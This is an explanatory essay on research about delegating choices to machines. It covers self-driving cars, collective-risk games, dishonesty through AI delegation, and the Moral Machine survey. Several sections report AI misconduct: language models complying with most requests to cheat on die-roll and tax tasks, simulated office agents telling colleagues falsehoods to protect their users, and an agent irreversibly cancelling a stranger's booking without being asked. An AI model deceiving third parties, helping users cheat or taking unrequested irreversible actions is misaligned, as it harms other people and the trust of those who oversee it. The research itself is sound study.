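De Melo, Marsella and Gratch found in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019) that people program a car to be more cooperative than they are when they drive it. They ran five experiments with 1,225 volunteers. In the first, according to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, 96 Americans recruited online each played with three other people. When their simulated car stopped, they decided whether to run the air conditioning. Running it made the person in the car more comfortable, but leaving it off saved energy, which was better for the group. Half decided on the spot, as drivers, and half programmed the car in advance. They did this ten times, without communicating with the other players.

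Participants who programmed their car were more likely to have the air conditioning off, regardless of how selfish or selfless they had rated themselves. The difference was statistically significant, meaning it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still be small.

In *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, Carne summarises the other four experiments. The second supported the explanation that programming makes selfish short-term rewards less salient, so people give more weight to the common good. In the third, participants could reprogram their car during the game, and those who programmed still cooperated more. In the fourth, people adjusted their programs after seeing how the others behaved, but programming encouraged cooperation whether the others were cooperative or competitive. The fifth found the same effect using an abstract dilemma instead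 of a car.

Earlier research on human intermediaries had led Gratch to expect that AI representatives might make people more selfish, he said in USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). He now thinks having to consider a decision carefully in advance makes people care more about cooperation and fairness.

This explanation fits small, repeated choices such as cooling a car or letting another driver merge, where the selfish reward is immediate and thinking ahead makes it less tempting. It fits less well when people program how a self-driving car should act in a crash. A car that protects its passengers first slightly lowers their risk of death over years of driving. Drivers don't feel that benefit as a passing temptation, and buyers who think ahead carefully are more likely to notice it. Also, the car's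 owner did the programming in the experiments, but de Melo and colleagues point out that manufacturers and governments may do much of it in practice.

### A game with a shared target

In a collective-risk game, unlike the air-conditioning game, a group has to reach a target together or risk losing everything, as countries might when they try to avoid dangerous climate change. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), 460 people played one in groups of four. Each player started with 40 coins and could put up to 4 of them into a joint account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached 80 coins by the end, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 50 per cent chance of losing it.

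A fair share of the target is 20 coins. If everyone in the group pays that share, each player keeps the other 20 for certain. If nobody pays anything, each player has an even chance of keeping 40 coins, which is also worth 20 on average. When the risk is *r*, paying nothing is worth 40 × (1 − *r*) coins, so a higher risk makes meeting the target more attractive. The table compares the 50 per cent risk with the 90 per cent risk that other experimenters have used.

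| Expected coins for each player | Risk of 50% | Risk of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays 20 and the group reaches the target | 20 | 20 |
| Nobody pays anything | 20 | 4 |
| Everyone pays almost 20 and the group just misses | about 10 | about 2 |

With a 90 per cent risk, the game is a coordination problem. If the others each pay 20, a player who pays nothing makes the group miss its target and cuts her expected coins from 20 to 4, so she has no reason to drop out alone. The players may still argue over who pays how much, because any split that adds up to the target is enough.

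With a 50 per cent risk, she loses nothing on average by dropping out. She has an even chance of keeping her 40 coins, but the others, who have already paid, can expect to keep an average of only 10 each. If the other three cover the whole target, at about 27 coins each, she keeps all 40. She has a reason to pay only if she dislikes risk or cares about the group. Terrucha and colleagues chose this risk because a group that misses the target may have decided to gamble, whereas at 90 per cent it would almost certainly have failed to coordinate.

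In 44 of the groups, people played round by round. In the other 71, each person configured a software agent before the game and could not change it during play. They chose the agent's opening payment and filled in a table that set its later payments according to the others' average payment in the previous round. They also chose a level of the joint account at which the agent would switch to a second table of the same kind. Fischbacher and colleagues gave their students in Zurich a similar form, but here the agent followed the tables for the whole game. Only 32 of the 284 people who delegated filled in a first table in which the agent's payment did not depend on what the others paid.

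Terrucha and colleagues also varied the payments allowed. Some groups could pay 0, 2 or 4 coins per round, and others could pay any whole number from 0 to 4. With three options, the delegating groups paid significantly more than those who played for themselves, putting an average of almost 92 coins in the joint account. But they reached the target no more often, since overpaying in one group does not help another that falls short. With five options, the two kinds of group paid similar amounts, but 91 per cent of the groups who played for themselves reached the target, compared with about half of the delegating groups.

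The delegating groups aimed at about the right total but often missed it. If three agents pay 2 coins a round and the fourth pays 1, the group ends up with 70 coins. People watching the account would notice the shortfall and could pay more in the last rounds, but an agent can only do what its table allows. Near misses are expensive, as the last row of the payoff table shows. If players pay about 20 coins each and half the groups fall just short, a player's expected payoff is about 15 coins, which is less than if nobody had paid. With a 91 per cent success rate, it would be about 19.

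The number of options had a larger effect on people who played for themselves. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that this is because paying nothing provokes the other players. With three options, anyone who wants to pay less than 2 has to pay nothing, but with five they can pay 1 and cause less offence.

Participants learned only after the first game that they would play a second one with the same group, so they had no reason to build a reputation in the first. Delegators could reprogram their agents for the second game. Groups who had failed while playing for themselves tended to pay less the second time and were less likely to reach the target than groups who had succeeded. Delegators in failed groups raised their payments, even though payments within delegating groups had been more unequal. Terrucha and colleagues think that people who delegate treat a failure as a mistake to correct, while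 people who play for themselves hold grudges. However, only seven of the groups who played for themselves failed the first game, so the evidence for grudges is weak. Delegators had also seen each other's tables between the games. Someone who finds that a low payer's agent was programmed to respond to others has less reason to consider its owner a free rider.

### Binding oneself by program

An earlier experiment by members of the same team found a clearer benefit (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*). It used groups of six, a target of 120 coins and a 90 per cent risk. Players could pay 0, 2 or 4 coins a round. Some chose one of five ready-made agents, labelled only with letters and descriptions of their behaviour. Others configured their own.

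| Who played | Groups | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 66.7% |
| Ready-made agents | 15 | 87% |
| Agents configured by participants | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 68.8% |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues explain the higher success rate by treating the agent as a commitment device. Its owner chooses it with the group's target in mind, before anyone has behaved selfishly. Once the game starts, she cannot give in to the temptation to let others pay, or retaliate when she feels betrayed. Of the 48 people who configured an agent, only 4 programmed it to pay nothing, while 15 programmed it to pay exactly 2 in every round.

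The results from the mixed groups are consistent with this account. The agents in these groups came from groups that had succeeded in the configured-agent condition, but the other half of the members were people, who could still change course. The mixed groups did hardly better than groups of people. In the five mixed groups that failed, 12 of the 15 people thought the humans had contributed more, although the agents had contributed very slightly more.

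The sample was small, though. Eight of the 12 human groups reached the target, and two more successes would have raised their rate to 83 per cent, close to that of the delegating groups. Terrucha and colleagues, with more groups, found that delegation gave no advantage in reaching the target. They suggest the smaller groups, lower risk and wider choice of payments as possible reasons. The software also differed, since the ready-made agents of 2022 stopped paying when the account reached the target, whereas the 2025 agents stopped only if their owners had programmed them to.

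Commitment in these games therefore protects a group from quarrels and second thoughts, but it also prevents sensible corrections. At a 90 per cent risk, where a breakdown of trust is disastrous, the protection may be worth losing those corrections. In small groups with finely graded payments, people who could see the account and adjust did very well without commitment. Most participants in the 2022 experiment said they would rather play for themselves next time, although those who had configured their own agent were more willing to delegate again.

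### Cheating through a machine

A selfish program in a collective-risk game doesn't break the rules. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people use machines to break a rule that they accept when acting for themselves. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

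In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the report to a machine in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each number on the die, such as reporting a 3 as a 3 or as a 6. Others trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, sometimes inflated or always six. The rest gave it a general goal by setting a dial with seven positions between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In the second study, with 801 people, those offered a machine could decline it and report for themselves. About half delegated. The table shows how many people were fully honest, with margins of error for those who delegated and those in the group without a machine.

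| Method of reporting | Honest, roughly | Margin, study 1 | Margin, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls oneself | 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Writing explicit rules | 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Choosing training examples | 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Setting a general goal | 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

Köbis and colleagues had predicted that people would be less honest when they instructed a machine through examples or goals, because they could then get a dishonest report without spelling it out. They had not expected honesty to drop from 95 to 75 per cent when people gave the machine explicit rules.

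The 15 per cent figure makes the dial look worse than it is, because only one of its seven positions counted as honest. A person who set it at random would have chosen that position about one time in seven, or 14 per cent. Someone who set it one notch away from accuracy counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers themselves instead of these categories, and the pattern held when they changed the labels on the dial.

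In a third study, 390 participants each wrote two instructions in ordinary language, one for a human agent and one for a chatbot, and later stated what they had wanted each to report. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, similar to the share with explicit rules. Participants did not ask the chatbot to cheat significantly more often than they asked the human agent.

The agents' behaviour differed far more than the instructions did. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them a bonus for matching what the writer wanted. Many reported honestly even when told to cheat as much as possible, and so lost part of the bonus. Across the die-roll task and a later tax task, human agents obeyed about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible. Language models obeyed about 95 per cent in the die-roll task and 60 per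 cent in the tax task.

Fifty-five of the 390 participants, about 14 per cent, asked the chatbot for full cheating. At that rate, out of a hundred people, four to six would get a human agent to lie for them, and about 13 would get a machine to do so. Employees who refuse to falsify reports help make people comply with rules, even though no law or contract mentions them. When a machine takes over their work, this protection disappears unless somebody builds another safeguard.

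### Which guardrails worked

Köbis and colleagues tested short messages, called guardrails, meant to keep the model honest. A general message was a reminder that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity. A specific message described inaccurate reporting of the die roll as a form of dishonesty. The strictest included the words "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". The researchers put each message either in the system prompt, which contains a company's standing instructions to the model and is hidden from users, or at the end of the user's request.

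The researchers tested four models in January 2025. Without a guardrail, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98 per cent of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 obeyed 79 per cent. All six guardrails, each a combination of message and position, made GPT-4 mostly honest. The other three models still cheated in most cases unless the guardrail was an explicit prohibition at the end of the user's request. GPT-4 was the oldest of the four, so progress in other respects had not made the models easier to restrain. The percentages may not hold for the models that have since succeeded these four.

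In the tax task, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, with 35 per cent of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. The models were less willing to cheat here, perhaps because tax evasion is a familiar wrong, but without a guardrail all four still complied more than half the time. The prohibition in the user's request again worked best. Milder messages there were also usually enough, except with Llama 3.3. The specific reminder in the system prompt had no detectable effect.

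The most effective guardrail is therefore also the least practical, because someone has to write a separate prohibition for each kind of misconduct and add it to the user's request. A user who asks for a false tax return will not add a sentence forbidding it. A company could add the prohibition automatically, as the experimenters did, but it would have to foresee the task.

### When delegation makes people better and when it makes them worse

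These findings may differ because the temptation arises at different times. A commitment device works against temptation that comes later. In the collective-risk game, the urge to stop paying grows as a player watches others hold back, but by then her program is already running. A person instructing a machine about die rolls is tempted while she writes the instruction, because she knows that sixes pay more, so deciding in advance doesn't prevent the lie. The car buyer is also tempted while making the decision, in the showroom.

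Timing does not explain everything. In the third experiment by de Melo and colleagues, people could reprogram their cars at any time, so they had committed to nothing, yet they still cooperated more. Fernández Domingos and colleagues also cite an earlier study by de Melo, in which people behaved more fairly when they acted through a machine, and just as fairly when they stated in advance what they would do in each situation. In these cases, the benefit seems to come from planning ahead, whether or not a machine is involved.

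The form of the instruction also affects how people behave. Participants in the cooperation experiments gave exact instructions, such as leaving the air conditioning off or paying 2 coins when the others pay 2. Of the methods Köbis and colleagues tested, these most resemble explicit rules, with which about three quarters of people stayed honest. Setting a general goal was the only method with which a majority were dishonest. A fairer comparison would give players of the collective-risk game a dial between "reach the target" and "keep my coins". Many of them might choose a more selfish setting than they would be willing to write in a table.

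Vague instructions seem to lead to more cheating because they let people get dishonest reports without asking for them, not because people don't realise what the machine will do. When Köbis and colleagues showed the training examples to a separate group, most people correctly predicted how the machine would behave. Someone who picked the examples in which every report was a six could therefore see what the machine would do, but she didn't have to tell it to lie. Another experiment in their supplementary material supports this reading. Participants chose an agent after seeing a series of its past reports, and they preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine. They were also more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. The past reports made it quite clear how an agent behaved, but participants could choose a dishonest one without telling it to lie.

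People can therefore keep their self-respect by letting the machine make the false report, even if they know it will. They can deny that they meant to cheat more easily than they can deny the facts, since the rolls appeared on a screen and they had little reason to think the truth was hidden. This deniability does not explain why honesty also fell with explicit rules, where people had to write that a 3 should count as a 6. Writing a false rule may still feel less like lying than entering ten false numbers, or the rule may have made people think of the task as a game to win.

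The tasks also differ in who is harmed. Cheating in the die-roll task takes money only from the researchers who fund it, whereas a player who holds back in a collective-risk game hurts three or five other people with coins of their own. But harming a charity did not deter many people in the tax experiment, where cheating took money from the Red Cross, which participants strongly supported. About 11 per cent (76 of 695) asked the machine to declare none of their income, compared with 14 per cent who asked for full cheating on the die rolls. This comparison is rough because the tasks differ in other ways. On average, people also asked machines to declare slightly less of their income than they asked human agents to declare, 82.9 per cent against 85.0.

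People may care more about victims they meet directly. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) matched 1,198 people with machine partners. Participants were considerably more generous and reciprocal toward the machine if they knew that a person would receive its earnings. Players in the delegated collective-risk games knew that every agent acted for a person, but a user whose software deals with other software over the internet may never think of the people that software acts for.

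The interface explains the largest differences in honesty, and the timing of the temptation explains why commitment helps in some tasks and is useless in others. How much the victim's identity matters is harder to judge, because the experimenters changed the victim and the task together. Separating the explanations would require running the same social dilemma with both explicit tables and vague goals, and varying whether other players or the experimenter bear the losses.

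### A loyal agent for oneself and honest agents for everyone else

A personal AI agent manages its user's messages, appointments and purchases, and deals with other people on her behalf. It combines the features that encouraged dishonesty in the experiments. The user gives it a broad goal, such as getting the best price, so that she doesn't have to spell out the steps, and she may never see what it told the seller.

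She also has the same kind of divided interest as the car buyer. Suppose people use agents to trade second-hand goods, and everyone buys as often as they sell. A buyer gains 3 points when the seller's agent describes the goods honestly, and a seller gains 1 extra point when their own agent describes them misleadingly.

| Points for one person | All other agents are honest | All other agents mislead |
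|---|---|---|
| **Own agent is honest** | 3 | 0 |
| **Own agent misleads** | 4 | 1 |

As with cars, she would vote for a rule that makes all agents honest but pick a misleading agent for herself, because it earns her an extra point whichever agents the others use.

Agents can mislead others on a user's behalf without being asked to. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated an office in which four employees let their agents divide up the work. Two employees, Alice and Carol, had told friends in confidence that they wanted to avoid a colleague, Bob, who had harassed them, but one of them had to work with him. The agents could read these private messages but had been told not to reveal their contents. Another agent kept demanding concrete reasons from anyone who declined a task.

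An agent in this position could give a false reason, reveal what it had been told in confidence, refuse to explain, or back down. Of 140 agents running on open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob. Of these, 107 made false claims about matters like skills and schedules or presented a true but irrelevant fact as the real reason. Most attempts to divide the work failed because neither Alice's agent nor Carol's would back down, so having two loyal agents left the office as a whole worse off.

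The setting was designed to leave no good way out, so these figures do not show how often agents mislead people in real offices. The case also shows that a simple rule of honesty would be too crude, since few people would want Alice's agent to tell Bob why she is avoiding him. A better rule might forbid false reasons but let an agent decline to give a reason. That would protect Alice's secret, but the work would remain undivided until somebody gave way or a manager stepped in.

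An agent's loyalty to its user can also harm people outside the conversation. Taraz and colleagues describe a widely reported case from August 2026 in which a man asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent cancelled another member's booking, which the man had not asked it to do, and it could not undo the cancellation.

Users have some selfish reasons to prefer an honest agent. Researchers call people's reluctance to cooperate with bots the machine penalty. According to *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, agents built on language models can avoid this penalty if they behave fairly, but not if they behave selfishly or even altruistically. Someone who deals repeatedly with the same partners may therefore lose by sending a ruthless agent, though she has less to lose in a single sale to a stranger.

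People also show some support for machines that enforce honesty. Across five studies, *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) found that consumers rate AI more highly than humans at upholding moral rules that others have already set. They think a machine has no ulterior motive, whereas a human enforcer might. That trust may not extend to a personal agent, which acts on its owner's motives.

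Participants in the supplementary experiment by Köbis and colleagues chose dishonest agents for themselves, but the full pattern also includes wanting honest agents for everybody else. To test both, an experimenter could have people choose an agent for their own use, with money at stake, and then vote on a rule that binds all agents, including their own. The 2015 surveys asked similar questions about cars, but the cars were imaginary. A company or government that looked at the answers to only one of the two questions could easily misread what people want.

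Even if the vote favoured honesty, a company that made its agents stricter could lose customers to a competitor with more obliging agents, as a robotaxi company might. A common standard would remove that pressure. It would also be easier to check than a crash program, because an auditor can have an agent report die rolls or taxes thousands of times a day. Instructions to an agent may also leave a written record, which makes it harder for people to deny having asked for a lie.

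Interface design could help even without a standard. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that let people claim they did not know how the machine would interpret their instructions. Before writing an advertisement for a bicycle, an agent could ask its user whether it may overstate the bicycle's condition. Users who would happily set a dial to profit might hesitate to answer yes, though some would switch to an agent that didn't ask.

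People could also keep sensitive tasks for themselves. In both the die-roll study with written instructions and the tax study, 74 per cent of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future, so Köbis and colleagues suggest making that the default. But the preference was strongest among honest participants. If they stop delegating and the others don't, a larger share of the people still using agents will want them to cheat.

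## The Moral Machine: collecting forty million judgments

Most of the surveys and experiments described so far asked a few hundred or a few thousand people, usually from the United States or Europe, about one or two features of a situation. In June 2016, Rahwan and his colleagues opened the Moral Machine, a website where anyone could judge what a self-driving car should do in a crash. The site went viral, and *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

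### Why its makers wanted so many people

A conventional survey can ask whether people would rather save many lives than few, or the young than the old. Awad and colleagues wanted to measure nine such preferences together. In their scenes, they varied whether the car stays on course or swerves, whether the people at risk are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. They also varied the victims' number, age, sex, fitness, social status and species, which included dogs and cats.

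The Moral Machine can generate about 26 million scenes. Scenes about age use six possible pairs, such as a boy against a man or a woman against an elderly woman, and each scene contains one to five pairs in any mixture. That gives 461 match-ups for age, and 1,421,927 across all six traits of the victims. Each match-up can appear with either group in the car's path, with three arrangements of passengers and pedestrians, and with three states of the crossing signals, so it has 18 versions.

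Forty million answers therefore come to fewer than two per scene. The website could measure how much each feature matters to people on average across many crashes, but not what they think of any particular crash.

The second reason for the scale was that preferences might differ between countries. Awad and colleagues argue that recruiting representative samples in hundreds of countries would be extremely hard, and testing nine factors in each close to impossible, so they let people find the site on their own. Their comparison of countries included any country with at least 100 respondents. By that standard, 13,000 people spread evenly over 130 countries would have been enough, so reaching many countries mattered more than the total number of respondents.

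### Thirteen crashes in a session

In every scene, the brakes of a self-driving car have failed. One picture shows what happens if the car stays on course and the other what happens if it swerves. Each outcome kills one group of one to five characters and spares another, and the user clicks on the outcome she prefers. The twenty characters include a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a cat. Awad and colleagues left out the option of slowing down and stopping so that nobody could escape the dilemma.

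A session has thirteen scenes. Twelve test the six traits of the victims, with two for each trait, and one is entirely random. The signals, the position of each group and the direction of the car vary at random throughout. At the end, the site shows the user which character she spared most often and how her priorities compare with other users' average. She can also fill in a survey about her age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, and 492,921 people did.

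### Turning choices into a number

Awad and colleagues measured how much each attribute matters with the average marginal component effect. This is the difference in a group's probability of being spared when that attribute changes, averaged over all the other attributes. The table below uses invented numbers to illustrate this for age, with crossing signals as the only other attribute. In each scene, a young group and an old group are both on foot, either with no signals or with one group crossing on green and the other on red.

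| Signal facing the group | Spared if young | Spared if old | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signals | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Green | 90% | 45% | 45 points |
| Red | 55% | 10% | 45 points |
| **Average** | **75%** | **25%** | **50 points** |

A young group on green always faces an old group on red, so the 90 per cent and the 10 per cent describe the same scenes and add up to 100. The average marginal component effect of being young is the bottom right figure, 50 points or 0.50. The three rows have to count equally. If half of the scenes had no signals and the researchers pooled all the answers, the result would be 0.525. The Moral Machine showed scenes without signals more often, so Awad and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for this.

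The real result for age was 0.49. The young always faced the old in these scenes, so the two probabilities add up to one. Respondents therefore spared the younger group about 74.5 per cent of the time and the older group about 25.5 per cent.

This figure does not mean that 49 per cent of people prefer to save the young, and it reveals little about how opinion divides. Everybody might spare the young three times in four. Or half of the respondents might always spare them while the other half ignore age and so spare them half the time. Both populations would give an effect of about 0.50.

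The figure and the ranking of the nine preferences also depend partly on the scenes the designers chose. Awad and colleagues estimate that if the site had included as many scenes with similar groups on both sides, the effect of age would have halved, while the effects of signals, swerving and being a passenger would have grown.

### What the visitors preferred

Respondents most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and younger people over older ones. Awad and colleagues suggest treating these three preferences as building blocks for machine ethics, or at least as topics that policymakers must address. The preferences for letting the car stay on course (0.06) and for sparing pedestrians over passengers were weak. In comparisons of single characters with an ordinary adult, users spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman most often, and they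 spared the criminal less often than the dog.

The respondents' characteristics made little difference. When the analysis included all six that the survey recorded, none changed any of the nine preferences by as much as 0.1. Men preferred to spare women, though by 0.06 less than women did, and more religious people were somewhat keener to spare humans over pets. Splitting the respondents by any characteristic, including age, income or politics, never reversed a preference. Awad and colleagues conclude that policymakers can largely ignore these differences. That is fair if policymakers only want to know what men or conservatives prefer on average, but individuals within each group may still disagree sharply, as in the two populations that both produce 0.50.

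### Three clusters of countries

Differences between countries were larger. For each of the 130 countries, Awad and colleagues calculated all nine effects and converted them into z-scores, the number of standard deviations above or below the average country. They treated each country's nine z-scores as coordinates in a nine-dimensional space, so the distance between two countries measures how differently their populations answered. They then grouped the countries with a clustering procedure that starts with each country in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups that, when combined, add the least to the variation within groups.

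The analysis grouped countries into three large clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster combines Latin America with France and some territories once under French leadership. The same clusters appeared among respondents who relied on the pictures and never opened the written descriptions, so differences in translation probably did not cause them.

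The clusters differed most clearly over age and status. The preferences for sparing young people and people of higher status were both much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a strong one for women and for fit people. All three clusters favoured pedestrians over passengers, and people crossing legally over jaywalkers, to about the same extent.

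Z-scores can make modest differences look dramatic. Suppose the average effect of being young were 0.49 and the standard deviation 0.05. A country at 0.39 would score −2, which looks like hostility to the young on a chart, even though its people would still spare them about 70 per cent of the time. The project's public website instead uses a scale from 0, for the country with the weakest preference, to 1, for the country with the strongest. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) reuses these scores as a benchmark for robots' moral choices in different countries.

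| Relative strength among 117 countries | USA | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing more people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Sparing the young | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Sparing people of higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japan's score of 0.00 means that its preference for sparing more people was the weakest of the 117 countries, not that Japanese respondents didn't care how many people were spared. A robot maker that took the score as indifference would misjudge what its Japanese customers want.

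Awad and colleagues also looked for country traits that correlate with these differences. Respondents in individualistic cultures cared more about sparing the larger number of people, and those in collectivistic cultures, which stress respect for older members, cared less about sparing the young. Respondents in countries with higher incomes and stronger rule of law were less inclined to spare jaywalkers. These patterns make it less likely that the differences between countries are noise, but they don't show what causes them.

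### The same direction with different weights

In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad and colleagues write that most countries agree on the direction of the preferences but differ considerably in their strength. Agreement on direction is of limited help in setting a worldwide rule, because when two preferences conflict, a car needs weights to choose between them.

Suppose that people in country A give 3 points to each additional life saved and 2 points to saving a child, while people in country B give 2 points to each additional life and 3 to saving a child. Both would save two children rather than one elderly man. But if a car must hit either one child or two elderly people, people in A would spare the two elderly people and people in B would spare the child. No single program satisfies both countries, even though both prefer to save more lives and to save children over elderly people.

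The Moral Machine offers less evidence on such conflicts than its size suggests. In the scenes about age, both groups had the same number of people. In the scenes about numbers, the larger group consisted of the same characters as the smaller one plus some extra, so respondents didn't have to choose between saving more lives and saving the kind of people they favoured. A choice between one child and two elderly people could appear only in the single random scene of each session. Researchers can estimate from the data how people in a country would trade one preference against another, but only with a statistical model.

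Countries may not need to agree on how cars should weigh lives. Drivers on the same road must keep to the same side, but a car in one country is no less safe because cars in another are programmed to weigh lives differently. Software could switch at the border, much as drivers adjust to a new speed limit. A uniform rule would save manufacturers the cost of several versions, and they wouldn't have to explain why the same car would kill different people depending on which country it was in. These benefits are real, but smaller than the benefit of agreeing on which side of the road to drive on.

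Anyone who wants one rule has to decide how much each country counts. In the worldwide figures, each decision counts equally, so the countries with the most visitors, including the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France, have the most influence. Weighting countries equally would give Luxembourg as much influence as India, and weighting them by population would let a few large countries dominate. Awad and colleagues call each option both justifiable and open to criticism.

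A recent re-analysis, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), takes the second option. It treats 137 countries as voters, each with a set of moral weights learned from its respondents' choices, to study which policies the countries could jointly accept. One version uses 10,000 randomly generated dilemmas, and a country approves a policy if the two agree on more than half of the dilemmas on which the country has a strong opinion. This standard is lenient, since a policy that chose by coin toss would agree with the country about half the time. A country could approve a policy and still disagree with it on four in ten of these dilemmas.

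### Who answered, and what they were shown

The respondents were self-selected. About 70 per cent were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Awad and colleagues argue that these people resemble the likely early buyers of self-driving cars. That resemblance makes the sample much more useful for studying the views of buyers than the views of everyone who will share the road with them.

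They also checked whether a more typical sample would have answered differently by reweighting the American respondents to match census data on age, sex, income and education. The strongest preferences barely changed, and only the preference for sparing pedestrians shifted noticeably. The check is valid only if people who visit such a website think like demographically similar people who don't. It also covers only one country, and some of the other 129 had little more than a hundred respondents.

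The dilemmas attracted as much criticism as the sample. Respondents knew for certain who was a child, who was a doctor and who would die, whereas a real car would have blurred sensor data, many possible manoeuvres and only rough odds for each. The scenario is also improbable, because it requires a car with failed brakes to be moving fast towards a crossing while the pedestrians stand still.

In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad and colleagues answer that simple scenes isolate general principles, while a realistic crash would yield conclusions only about crashes just like it. They argue that even one crash involving a moral dilemma, however improbable, could greatly damage public trust, and that cars also distribute small risks all the time. They admit that people's answers about deaths that are certain don't settle how to distribute small risks. A person who would sacrifice one passenger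 for two cyclists might not accept a thousand slightly riskier trips for passengers in exchange for a slightly safer year for cyclists, even if the expected number of deaths were the same. Awad and colleagues see the answers as a starting point for research on those tradeoffs, but not as sufficient for programming a car.

### The missing third option

Moral Machine users had no way to say that a car should ignore whether its victims are men or women. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) argues that the lack of such an option made people seem to want unequal treatment. Bigman and Gray asked 2,352 people, in samples roughly representative of the United States and Britain, how self-driving cars should be programmed to treat one feature at a time. About half had to choose which group to save, and their answers closely matched those on the Moral Machine. This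 match is better evidence than the reweighting that self-selection did not distort the main results, at least in these two countries.

The other half could also choose to treat both groups equally. Among people forced to choose, 87.7 per cent saved women over men, but 97.9 per cent of those who could choose equal treatment did so. It seems most people will decide by sex if they must but would rather not. In a second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was to decide who dies without considering personal features. Large majorities again chose it for sex (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8) and status (84.7), though 53.1 per cent still preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 89.9 per cent of 993 people preferred a car that considers only things like the number of lives at stake over one that also considers who the victims are.

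Awad and colleagues replied in the same journal with *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020). They pointed out that the first two options in the first study contained the word "kill" and the third did not. With the more neutral wording of the second study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

Awad and colleagues also published data from the survey at the end of the Moral Machine, where users could set a slider for each of the nine factors. Placing it in the middle meant the factor should not count. Among 585,531 users, the middle was the most common setting for sex and fitness, but not for age. Social status was the only factor for which the slider settings clearly differed from people's choices in the scenes. Their choices favoured those of higher status, but on the slider they asked for equal treatment. The researchers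 take this as a sign of a bias that people would be unhappy to see a car act on.

The sliders are not a neutral test either, because each one started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices. Someone who had just spared several children would find the age slider already set towards the young. The pattern was similar among users who had moved the slider, but they had also started from the estimated position.

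In their reply, Awad and colleagues also say that users who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it in the scenes, and that the preference for the young would have vanished if millions had done so. It would have vanished only if nearly everybody had ignored age. As the earlier arithmetic shows, half of the respondents could have ignored age completely and the result would still have been about 0.50.

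By this point, the two sides agree about sex, fitness and status but still dispute age. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that "equal treatment" is too vague to test. Impartiality determines which facts a car should disregard, but not what it should do. If a woman is in the car's path and a man is beside it, staying on course is impartial because it ignores sex, but it gives the two people very different chances of survival. Choosing at random gives them the same chance. And if staying on course would kill a mother and her child, while swerving would kill only one of them, a car that never swerves kills one more person than it has to. An impartial car therefore needs a further rule, and sometimes a combination of rules.

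They gave 102 people a third option that named such a rule: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Across all the dilemmas, participants chose the impartial option 68 per cent of the time. Staying on course was the most popular version at 76 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for random choice and 61 per cent for alternating. Large majorities chose the impartial options for sex (90 per cent) and status (74 per cent), but not for age. Across these results and the earlier ones from Bigman and Gray, the share choosing the impartial option for age falls as that option is described more concretely.

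| Impartial option offered when a child and an elderly person are at risk | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Treat their lives equally | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features | 61.1% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate | 41.2% |

The samples differ, and the last one is small, so wording may not explain the whole drop. But the result is notable because Bigman, who started the dispute, helped produce it. When people in this sample could see that an impartial car would sometimes kill the child, a majority wanted the car to save the child.

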